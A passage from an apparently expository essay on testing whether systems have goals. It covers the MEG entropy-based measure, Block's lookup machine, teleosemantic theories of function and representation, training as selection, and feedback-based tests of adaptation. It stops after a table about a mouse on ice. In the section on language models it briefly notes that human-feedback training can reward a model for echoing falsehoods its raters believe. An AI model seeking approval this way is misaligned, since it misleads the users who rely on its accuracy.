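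What behaviour does this goal predict? If it predicted perfect success, a single mistake would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that the mouse could achieve, and for each one they take the most random policy that achieves it. That policy assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, so they call their score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.) For a single decision, these policies have the form

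π_β(a|s) = exp(β E[U|a, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U|a′, s]),

where s is what the system observes, a is an action, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and E[U|a, s] is the utility to expect from a. The number β represents how strongly the system favours better actions. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect pursuit of the goal.

If the system's actual policy is π and it has n actions to choose from, its score is

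MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n)].

Here E_π is an average over what the system actually does, and the logarithms are natural. For several decisions, the formula adds up their contributions, using policies that take later decisions into account.

If a mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best-fitting β is ln 2, because exp(ln 2) = 2 and exp(−ln 2) = 1/2, and 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8. The expected log-probability of the mouse's choice is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln(1/2), or about −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its expected log-probability is 0 and its score is 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions.

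A mouse that always turns right is just as predictable, but it scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese. It finds the cheese only half the time, and no value of β predicts its behaviour better than chance.

Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels the effect. If β were fixed at 1, the perfect mouse's log-probability would be −0.13 under U and −0.018 under 2U, so the mouse would seem keener on cheese only because of the choice of units.

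β can also be negative, in which case the policy favours worse actions. A mouse that *never* goes to the cheese therefore scores 0.69 too, because a very large negative β predicts it perfectly. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's chess player again, who might want to win or might want to lose and choose her moves perversely. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result on the ground that the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with the cheese is an accident, and always missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always finding it. They add that anyone who prefers a negative score for avoidance can multiply by −1 whenever the system does worse than chance.

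If nothing the system does can affect the utility, the score is 0, because all actions have the same expected utility and every π_β chooses at random. For example, a farmer can't affect the weather, so she scores 0 for the goal of producing good weather, even when the weather suits her perfectly.

The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so a mouse with ten such choices could score up to 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret this rise as reflecting the extra evidence a longer task can provide. A higher score on a longer task therefore needn't indicate a more single-minded system.

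The measure was tested on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff. A wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The agent's score fell towards 0 as its moves were made more random. The score for reaching the target also fell when the target was enlarged from one square to as many as four, even though the agent was still acting optimally. More policies reach a larger target, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it.

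When MacDermott and colleagues searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour in the enlarged target area, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, and a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted this better than the reward the agent was actually maximizing.

They also prove that if a system's actions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, and nothing else connects them, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one, when any utility function over each is allowed. An investigator can therefore find signs of a goal for next week by looking at how the system affects tomorrow's outcome. But a high score doesn't show whether the system pursues tomorrow's outcome for its own sake.

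However, comparing a goal's predictions only with chance is a weak test. A mouse with a reflex that turns it towards the smell of cheese scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that would find another route if the first were blocked. Orseau and colleagues' method at least compares the reflex explanation with the goal explanation.

The choice of outcome also affects the score. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score when the outcome is its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how far a language model aims at the text it writes. A system's score may be misleadingly low if the investigator never thinks of the outcome it is really pursuing.

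### Goals that make no difference to behaviour

Rajcic and Søgaard test the measure on some deliberately awkward cases. In one, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so all strategies are equally good and searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. In another, a stone that craves cheese but can't move replaces the mouse. In the last, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes.

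They concede that the rule about causal influence may already deal with the stone, since the stone can't affect whether it gets any cheese. They think whether the rule deals with the black hole depends on how the modeller represents the mouse's choices. They also complain that a score of 0 is ambiguous. In a grid without cheese, 0 is both the highest and the lowest possible score, so all behaviour there is equally directed at cheese.

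MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that the chosen variables provide, and they warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The ambiguity of a 0 is a problem if we take it to mean that the mouse doesn't want cheese, since a hungry mouse in an empty grid may want cheese very much. We could resolve this by moving the mouse to a grid with some cheese in it or, in the black hole case, by making the black hole weak enough to escape. No similar change would help with the stone, because a test based on prediction can't detect a craving that could never affect what the stone does.

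A more practical worry is that the measure can fail to distinguish inability from indifference. A mouse with no sense of smell might be desperate for cheese and still do no better than chance at finding it. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a method that first measures what a system can do, then how much of that ability it uses for the task.

They also object that the measure was built for a single agent whose surroundings don't respond to it strategically. Suppose two mice are racing for the same cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The other mouse may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and the best response depends on which. Explaining each mouse's behaviour then requires knowing what it expects its rival to do, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

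An investigator can avoid this by holding one mouse's policy fixed and treating it as part of the environment. But the score then applies only to that opponent, and the choice of opponent can matter a lot, as in the earlier example of Dennett's chess program.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that behaves like a thinker but, in his view, does not think. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side's remarks are all sensible. Each time somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

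Suppose the programmers kept only conversations in which the machine tries to sell the other person an umbrella. "It wants to sell an umbrella" would then predict the machine's side of every conversation. By Orseau and colleagues' reasoning, the machine should count as an agent, because the goal can be stated in a few words while the list of conversations is unimaginably long.

Block maintains that a machine that only looks up its answers is about as intelligent as a toaster. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. Block would happily call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours, but he denies that looking up answers counts as intelligence. If having a goal also depends on how behaviour is produced, no amount of successful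 prediction can prove that a system has one.

One reply is that nobody could build the machine. Even if people could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, 30 turns would allow 10⁹⁰ sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle. But if a real system's behaviour is this varied, we can be confident that it isn't using a complete list.

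Dennett argues that a thermostat's internal state is hardly *about* temperature, because the same state could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave the thermostat eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would need a far more complicated interior, which would suit fewer other jobs. In practice, a test based only on behaviour therefore also limits the internal structure of any system that passes it.

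The machine also has no replies left in the sixty-first minute, when a real umbrella seller would still be talking. Programmers could make a list that passes a test of any given length, as Block points out, but every list will fail some longer test.

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose examining a system's internal states instead of comparing predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must act well without seeing the full state of its surroundings. Biehl and Virgo assume that an observer knows how the system's internal states change. The observer checks whether those states can be interpreted as beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, and whether the system always does what is best for some goal given those beliefs.

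This requirement is stricter than good prediction, but it may not exclude Block's machine. The machine's place in its list records the whole conversation so far, and an observer could calculate from that record what a rational umbrella seller should believe. Biehl and Virgo check whether an interpretation is consistent, and it can be consistent even if the machine doesn't work anything out for itself.

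How much Block's objection matters depends on why someone wants to know whether the machine has a goal. A customer who wants to predict the conversation can safely assume that the machine wants to sell her an umbrella. But someone who wants to stop the machine from selling umbrellas needs to know that it follows a list stored inside it, and will keep selling them even if the programmers who wrote the list lose interest.

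### Whether prediction is all there is to having a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from the difficulties of measurement that a score for goal-directedness reflects how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property the system has independently of the model. They argue that anyone who follows Dennett must accept that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid, each predicting well in its own context, and must therefore give up on objective measurement.

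Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Their predictions usually agree, but not always, and each treats his own failed predictions as noise. If neither predicts better in the long run, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right. He denies that this makes all interpretations equal. For example, nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers find in people's lives, although some astrologers have made money by selling them.

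Dennett's argument is stronger for comparisons between stated candidates. Once two people agree on the utility function, the environment and the rival description, either can check the score by arithmetic. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no such score measures how goal-directed a system is in general. For example, the apparent agency of the triangle that changed course depended on whether agents could change their minds.

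*Can AI systems have free will?* defends a more realist position than Dennett's. It treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as its definition. Physicists believe in gravity because they need it to explain how things move, but gravity isn't defined by its usefulness to them. Similarly, if nobody can adequately explain a system without treating it as an agent, that is a reason to think it really is one.

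The paper argues that goals are indispensable, even though a complete physical description is always available in principle, because the goal rather than the exact physical state makes the difference to an action. Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Without that intention she would have kept her arm down, and with it she would have raised her arm even if her neurons had been in a slightly different state. Her intention is therefore a better guide than the exact state of her brain to what she would have done in similar circumstances. The same reasoning supports Dennett's claim that the Martians would miss something about the stockbroker.

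Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a way to tell when a goal adds something to the mechanical account. An animal may look for food in many ways, set off by many different sights and smells. These activities are all ways of getting food, but physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that they share and the animal's other activities lack. A simple thermostat has only one way of warming a room, so the mechanical description already covers every case, and the goal adds only convenience.

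If successful prediction is only evidence of a goal, Block's machine is easier to accept, because a system whose behaviour fits a goal may not have one. Further conversation tests of an hour or less wouldn't show whether the machine has a goal of its own, since it would pass all of them. An investigator would have to ask how it came to behave as it does.

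## Testing what a system was selected for

The programmers of Block's machine kept the conversations in which it tries to sell an umbrella and threw the others away. This selection explains why the machine talks as it does, but nobody could learn about it just by talking to the machine. The history test relies on such facts about why a selecting process kept a system or a state inside it.

### What a heart is for

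A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. It does both at every beat, yet we say that hearts are for pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* credits the philosopher Larry Wright with the first developed defence, in 1973, of the view that history makes the difference. On his analysis, the function of X is Z if and only if

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
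2. X is there because it does Z.

Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Wright meant his formula to cover tools as well as organs.

Wright's formula has two well-known faults. A heart that can no longer pump doesn't meet the first condition, although pumping is still its function, which is why we say it has failed. The second condition is too easy to meet. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip lets the current through and persists because it does so, so by the formula its function is to conduct electricity. Wright later required the consequence to be a benefit of some kind.

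Most later defenders require a process of selection instead. Karen Neander (1991) defines an organ's function as whatever earlier organs of that type did that made the organism's ancestors fitter and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for it. An effect with this history is called a selected effect. Something can have a function that it usually fails to perform. The function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, though nearly all sperm die without doing so. Functions can also lapse. Penguins inherited their flippers from ancestors that flew, but flying is no longer the flippers' function, so some philosophers count only recent selection.

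The main rival view comes from Cummins, who holds that a part's function is its contribution to whatever ability of the larger system we are trying to explain. Defenders of selected effects reply that his view doesn't properly account for malfunction. It also makes functions depend on the investigator's interests, which would be awkward for anyone hoping to use functions to find a system's own goals.

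History also helps us choose between descriptions of the same behaviour. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan (2021) describes a mouse called Amos running across her kitchen floor. He is running away from the cat, towards a broom, towards London, and thirteen times as fast as the second hand of the clock. All of these descriptions are true, but only the first matters to the study of behaviour, because running away from predators helped Amos's ancestors survive and running towards London did not.

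### From functions to goals

People blink when something flies at their faces, and the function of the blink is to keep things out of their eyes. Millikan points out that they don't need to have this purpose in mind. The same is true of some learned behaviour. If a woman smiles whenever her husband blinks, he may start to blink more often. His blinks then have the function of making her smile, even if he never thinks about it.

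A heart likewise has a function but arguably no goal. For Millikan, an animal has goals of its own only if it achieves its biological purposes by making and using inner representations. Teleosemantic theories appeal to selected effects to explain what makes a state inside an animal represent something.

*Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) begins with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up. Papineau holds that the call means "eagle" because looking up is the right response when an eagle is about. It would still mean "eagle" even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls, since the monkeys gain nothing from false alarms.

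Suppose a system responds to a signal R with behaviour B, and the system's function is to achieve some end E. Then R represents the condition C under which B will bring about E. The signal and the system that responds to it can both be inside the same animal.

A goal differs from a state that describes the world. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) illustrates the difference with a list of groceries. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the list when it is an inventory, but in the bag when it is a shopping list. Millikan calls a state *directive* when its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they produce the outcome it represents. Desires are directive, and beliefs are descriptive.

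Papineau, too, holds that the content of a desire is the effect it has the function of producing. Thirst is a desire for water because its function is to get water into the body. Papineau does not count reproduction as the real goal of thirst, even though natural selection kept thirst because it helped animals to reproduce. He argues that each part of an organism has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. If an animal drinks and its stomach then malfunctions, the thirst has still performed its function, just as a heart has performed its function if it pumps blood that the lungs have failed to supply with oxygen.

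Simple animals may have states that are both descriptive and directive. When a hen finds food and calls, her chicks come and eat. The call is directive because its function is to bring the chicks to the food, and descriptive because it can't perform that function unless there is food there. Millikan named such states pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The call leads straight to action, so a chick doesn't have to combine a belief with a desire, the way a person does when she gets an umbrella from the cupboard because she believes it is there and wants to stay dry. A system could therefore have directive states without anything like a human desire.

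One objection is that people want things nobody has wanted before, such as to climb Mount Everest backward, and natural selection cannot have favoured those desires. Millikan replies that a mechanism can pass its function on to new products. The mechanism that colours a chameleon's skin has the function of matching the skin to the background, so a shade of brown that no chameleon has worn before has the function of matching the branch the chameleon is sitting on. Papineau adds that learning is itself a kind of selection, since it keeps some responses and drops others.

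Some desires, such as a desire for sunny weather, are harder to explain because they cannot contribute to their own satisfaction. Papineau could reply that they are made up of concepts that got their meaning from their role in other beliefs and desires, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this answer still needs to be spelled out.

### What a state needs besides a function

Having a selected effect can't be enough to make something a representation, or every organ would be one. The main theories add different conditions:

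- Millikan requires a producer and a consumer of the state that natural selection or learning has fitted to each other. The state must also belong to a set that varies systematically with what it represents. If a honey bee's dance points in a different direction, for example, so does the nectar.
- Papineau also places representations between a producer and a consumer. He attributes desires only to animals with a decision-making system in which information serves their various motives.
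- Neander's theory covers only perception. A state represents redness if the visual system has the function of responding to red things by going into that state, which requires that redness can cause the state.
- Nicholas Shea requires the system to produce an outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival must have stabilized this, although he also accepts functions that come from design. Finally, the system must work by means of internal parts that correlate with features of the world or mirror its structure.

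Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks what makes a directive state a representation. Her example of something that doesn't qualify is the heart. Its contractions reliably cause the blood to distribute oxygen, but as Carolyn Price remarked, it would be very unnatural to describe the heart as telling the blood to do so.

On one reading, Price proposes that a movement calls for an explanation in terms of goals if it serves different functions on different occasions. For example, someone who raises an arm may be waving to a friend or shielding her eyes from the sun. Ward objects that a bacterium uses the same whipping tail to reach food and to escape danger, and that this shows nothing about whether it contains a representation.

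Ward proposes instead that a directive state represents an outcome only if it can bring that outcome about through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex may lead the monkey to grasp an object with different fingers, depending on the object's shape and where the hand starts. A nerve cell that only makes one muscle contract is a mere trigger. Block's machine seems not to meet this condition, because it has no state that could lead it to try one sales pitch after another until the umbrella is sold.

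Ward's condition concerns what a state can cause rather than its history, so it is closer to the intervention test than to the history test. It can still be combined with the history test by requiring that a state was kept because it produced an outcome and that it can produce that outcome in more than one way. This combination would exclude the heart more clearly than Shea's conditions, which some critics consider too weak.

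### What the frog is snapping at

A frog flicks out its tongue at any small, dark, moving thing it sees. In the wild, enough of these things are flies to keep the frog fed. Does the signal in the frog's brain represent a fly, food, or something small, dark and moving?

Fodor argued that selection can't settle whether a frog's snapping is aimed at flies or at small, dark moving things. If all the flies in the frog's habitat were small, dark moving things, and all the small, dark moving things were flies, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other.

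The usual answer is to ask which property caused the trait to spread. This works for the heart, because pumping and thumping always go together but only pumping caused hearts to spread. It doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties of the fly made a causal difference. Being small, dark and moving set off the snap, while being nutritious made it worthwhile. The benefits also came in a series. Catching the fly put food in the frog's stomach, which put nutrients in its blood, which helped it have offspring, and natural selection favoured the signal for all of these effects.

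Three proposals disagree about when a frog has made a mistake:

| What the signal represents | Frog snaps at a speck of dirt | Frog snaps at a thrown pellet of meat |
|---|---|---|
| Frog food (Millikan) | Mistake | Correct |
| A flying insect (Papineau) | Mistake | Mistake |
| Something small, dark and moving (Neander) | Correct | Correct |

Millikan asks what had to be true for snapping to benefit the frog's ancestors, and answers that there had to be food. Critics reply that the food also had to be free of disease, with no hungry crow nearby, and that the frog's signal can't plausibly represent all that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan replies that the frog's visual system can't have the function of reporting infections or crows, because nothing that reaches its eyes carries information about them. Neander sets a stricter limit. She argues that selection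 can't have favoured a sensitivity to nutritional value, because frogs' eyes never had one.

Papineau again relies on specific functions. The prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught an insect, even if the frog then fails to swallow it. He doubts that frogs have desires, because separate channels of information guide their prey-catching, their movement around obstacles and their jumps away from threats, and brain damage can knock out one of these abilities while sparing the others.

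Some philosophers accept that the frog's signal has indeterminate content. Dennett sees no problem with this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Bergman (2021) compares it to ordinary vagueness, which need not extend to human beliefs.

The choice has practical consequences when the properties no longer occur together. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, whose only predators, the snorf, hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu respond to red and approach it. These kimu climb hills to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, so they multiply. Millikan's theory implies that their inner state represents the absence of snorf, whereas Pietroski thinks it represents red. The kimu would approach a red flag even if it stood among snorf.

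Price defends Millikan's view by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see something red. Papineau thinks the answer depends on how the kimu work inside. If their vision guides many kinds of behaviour, the state may well represent red, but if their vision only ever sends them uphill, he sees nothing wrong with saying that the state represents safety from snorf, their predators. Someone trying to keep kimu alive would do better to assume that they seek red things. History narrows the candidate goals to those that contributed to past success, but it may take a new situation to show which of them the creature will pursue.

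### A duplicate with no history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living man. The duplicate, Swampman, behaves just as the original would. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so none of his organs has a selected effect. According to standard teleosemantics, he therefore believes nothing and wants nothing, which many people find absurd.

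Some defenders accept that a Swampman has no desires, much as people stopped counting whales as fish once biology gave them good reason to. Millikan and Neander hold that a Swampman with desires is impossible in the same way as water without H₂O, which was never possible even though it was natural in 1700 to think it was.

Papineau claims only that teleosemantics describes what all actual representing systems have in common. They all have histories of selection, because nothing so complicated and useful comes about by chance. He admits that the theory would be false if a Swampman turned up, but until one does, he sees no point in leaving history out. Similarly, all real watches have designers, and it would be hard to understand how a watch works without asking what its parts are supposed to do, even if being designed is not part of what makes something a watch.

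Other philosophers define function with little or no reference to history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction. On these accounts, Swampman's heart could have the function of pumping. Critics have attacked Nanay's account heavily, and Piccinini's assumes that organisms have certain goals, which is what a test for goals was meant to establish.

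If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same parameters as a trained network, the two networks would behave identically in every situation, and any reason not to release one would also be a reason not to release the other. For predicting or controlling a system, its history therefore matters as evidence of how it works now. That evidence is strong because nobody gets a capable network by luck. Copying a trained network's file passes on what training produced, much as reproduction passes on genes, so an ordinary copy is not like Swampman.

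### Natural selection and market rules

Something has selected effects only if a selection process kept it because of those effects. Natural selection was not itself selected over rival processes because of its effects, so on this account it has no goals, however reliably it produces well-adapted organisms. A feature that influences how a species evolves, such as sexual reproduction, may have spread by selection, but its function would belong to that feature and not to evolution.

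Teleosemantics is meant to explain how purposes arise from something that has none, so it requires that natural selection have no purposes. Otherwise, those purposes would need explaining too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some supporters of teleosemantics have nevertheless written as if "Mother Nature" had purposes, and suggests that Millikan's talk of "biological purpose" is probably a metaphor. The conclusion that natural selection has no purposes follows from a definition, so no discovery about evolution could overturn it. Someone who treats history only as evidence of a goal can still apply the prediction and intervention tests to evolution.

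Gradient descent is different, because engineers designed it to reduce the loss and still use it for that purpose. It therefore has a function, at least for those who accept that functions can come from design.

People also design market rules and decide whether to keep them. If an exchange's directors adopted a rule that halts trading after a sharp fall in prices because they wanted to prevent panics, preventing panics is the rule's function. A rule can also acquire a function that nobody intended. Millikan argues that speakers keep using a form of words because of its effect on hearers, and that this effect is its function. Similarly, if exchanges with a certain custom attracted more traders and other exchanges copied the custom for that reason, its function is to attract traders, even if everyone defends it on grounds of fairness.

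Wright's man on the pole is a cautionary example here. A rule may stay in force because it makes its own repeal difficult, but it would be odd to call that its purpose. An investigator has to find out who kept the rule and why.

A rule can have a clear function without giving the market a goal. A trading halt, for example, works rather like a blink, responding in one fixed way whenever prices fall far enough. The tendency of prices to balance supply and demand has a function only if people set up or preserved markets because of it. If a market's operator writes down a target for trading volume and adjusts fees to meet it, the target is a directive representation, but the goal belongs to the operator rather than the market.

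### Training as the selecting process

Gradient descent has no population to select from, but several philosophers recognize selection without offspring. Papineau counts learning as selection, and Justin Garson proposes that a process need only retain some things rather than others. By that standard, a pattern in a network's parameters has a selected effect if training preserved it because something it did lowered the loss. Such a pattern meets Wright's second condition, since it is there because of what it does. This holds even if, as a stricter Darwinian might object, gradient descent calculates an improvement instead of trying out variants.

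Debate about what such a pattern could represent has mostly been about language models, and whether their states can describe anything beyond text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) starts from Stevan Harnad's example of trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where symbols lead to more symbols and never to the world. Language models turn words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, but they face much the same problem.

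Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's kind of theory to an algorithm that produces word vectors. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Mallory argues that these vectors are pushmi-pullyu representations and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. The vector for "frog" would then describe how people use the word, not frogs themselves.

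Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some models go further, especially those fine-tuned with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings serve as a reward. As *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) summarizes the argument, this training requires the model to align its outputs with the state of the world, and so could give it a function that involves the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that the models understand anything or know what they mean.

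*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) objects that models do not have the right training history for their internal states to represent the world. It argues that before fine-tuning, these states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the *beliefs* people have expressed in texts and ratings.

The objection resembles the puzzle about the frog, but here the training history supports one answer over the other. Suppose most raters believe that red enrages bulls. A model that agrees will be rated higher than one that correctly says it doesn't. A frog gains nothing from swallowing dirt that looks like a fly, but a model is rewarded for a falsehood that its raters believe. Approval therefore explains every reward the model received, including those that truth can't explain because the raters didn't recognize it.

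The objection is weaker when rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion. If training rewards a model when a program it wrote runs correctly, the states that training keeps for this reason have a function that involves what the program does. A model's states can also be about the world partly through their structure. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match between the structure of a model's internal states and that of some part of the world isn't enough by itself, but that models trained only on text may still represent the world if the match plays the right role. On Shea's theory, the match would have to help explain how the model achieves the outcomes that training stabilized.

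None of this shows that a model without such representations would be incompetent. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can understand things about the world even if its states are not directed at the world.

A network needs a directive state to have a goal, and far less has been written about directive states. Sen Sharma and colleagues found a plausible candidate, an encoding of the next sub-task. It seems to meet Ward's condition, because it usually also worked in a second programming language, where the same sub-task requires different code. It meets Millikan's condition if training kept such encodings because they got sub-tasks done.

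Even then, its goal would be to complete the sub-task rather than to reduce the loss, just as thirst makes an animal seek water rather than offspring. Training can therefore give a network goals without giving it the goal of reducing the loss. Those goals depend on which internal states training kept and what those states did when it kept them.

Engineers are in a better position than biologists to find out what a system was selected for. They can save copies of a network throughout its training, see when a state first appeared, and train the network again with a different reward. But they could know why training kept a state and still not know whether the network would act differently if its actions no longer had the effect that training rewarded.

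## Testing whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects

One way to test whether a system has a goal is to change what its actions do and see whether it acts differently. Suppose a mouse has learned to press the left of two levers for cheese, and somebody then swaps the wiring so that the right lever delivers it instead. A mouse that wants cheese should switch levers once it has had a chance to learn about the swap, whereas a mouse that presses the left lever merely out of habit will keep pressing it. The idea behind this test comes from 1940s work on machines that correct their own errors.

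### Machines that correct themselves

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and a goal.

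Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that only some machines have purposes of their own. A clock is useful to its owner, but its movement doesn't head towards any final state. A gun works just as well when somebody fires it at random. But they argued that a torpedo that homes in on a ship does have a purpose, because it uses signals from the ship to correct its course. This is negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the behaviour so as to reduce the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at how a machine's output depends on its input, so on their account a torpedo can have a purpose without representing it.

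A system with feedback can still fail. A machine chasing a moving light may turn too far, overcorrect, and swing more and more widely until it misses the light. Similarly, people with damage to the cerebellum can spill a glass of water because their hand swings further as it nears the mouth. Other purposeful movements aren't corrected along the way. When a snake strikes at a frog, the strike is probably over before any signal from the snake's eyes could adjust it.

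A torpedo can correct for changes in the ship's position, but not for a change in what its steering does. If somebody crossed the wires to its rudder, every correction would turn it further from the ship, as Levine's rewired thermostat made a cold room colder.

### The marble in the bowl

In the decades after the war, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel described two signs of a goal in biology. Behaviour is *plastic* if it can reach the same state by different routes or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if it adjusts to things that would otherwise keep it from that state. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives the example of a mammal's blood, which stays close to 90% water. When the level rises, the kidneys remove more water, and when it falls, the muscles release more.

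A marble in a bowl shows both signs. It reaches the bottom from any side and returns there when pushed, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Nagel admitted that if all such systems counted, nearly every process would, and there would be no point in calling anything goal-directed. He and others therefore looked for a further requirement to exclude the marble. Bedau rejects each of their proposals, mostly using unusual pendulums as counterexamples, which settle at their lowest point as a marble does.

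| Proposed requirement | Objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band depends on gravity and also on temperature, which changes the band's length |
| At least two independent forces restore the state | Gravity and magnetism both restore a steel pendulum that hangs above a magnet |
| The restoring forces coordinate with each other | This wrongly excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood separately |
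| The system's structure, and not just the laws of nature, makes corrections match disturbances | The marble also depends on structure, since it won't return to the bottom of a smashed bowl |
| The link between disturbance and correction is complicated | Anyone can complicate a pendulum, for example by making its length depend on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge |

Bedau concludes that the marble is not goal-directed, at least partly because its rolling has no value. On his view, a goal-directed system has to benefit something with interests of its own, such as a person, an animal or a plant. If an animal had an organ of balance that worked like a marble in a bowl, the marble would roll just as before, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because its rolling would help keep the animal upright.

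This proposal is hard to apply to a trained network, since whether a network has interests is at least as controversial as whether it has goals. People also pursue goals that do nobody any good. The contrast can be explained another way. Bedau also imagines people who use a marble and bowl to measure how steady a surface is. If the marble stopped indicating steadiness, they would presumably switch to another instrument, so the people and the marble would adapt as a combined system even though the marble alone would not.

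### Systems that return to a target

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if disturbed on the way. He accepts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak case. The system includes everything involved. When builders build a house, for example, it includes both the builders and the house, so nobody has to decide which part does the optimizing. This is close to the loose sense of "optimizer", in which an optimizer need not have a goal.

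One of Flint's examples of an optimizing system is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If somebody changes its current estimate to 3 while it is running, it returns to 1.414. It doesn't return there from every value, since changing the estimate to −3 would send it to −1.414. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because nudging one of them changes where they come to rest. A bottle with its cap on is not one either, because a water molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

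Optimizing systems differ in how many kinds of disturbance they can overcome. A barrier would stop a ball rolling down into a valley, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. They also differ in whether a tiny change to the system would give it a different target, which Flint calls retargetability and Kenton and colleagues call redirectability. Flipping a sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley. Generally, no such change would make a ball roll somewhere else, and somebody would have to alter the DNA in all of a tree's cells to make it grow leaves of another shape.

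Flint thinks redirectability may point towards something like the idea of an agent. Kenton and colleagues reply that it isn't clear how to use redirectability to find the agent within a system, because changing almost any part of a system changes the outcome. They propose instead changing how outcomes depend on actions and checking whether the system adapts its actions.

### The mouse on ice

A mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and has to go left or right. The ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse has to choose without knowing which. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

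P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. The table shows how changing the cheese, the ice or both affects these figures.

| Situation | Chance if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
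| Ice usually reverses the mouse's choice (p = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both changes | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese slightly more often on the right (q = 0.6) | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

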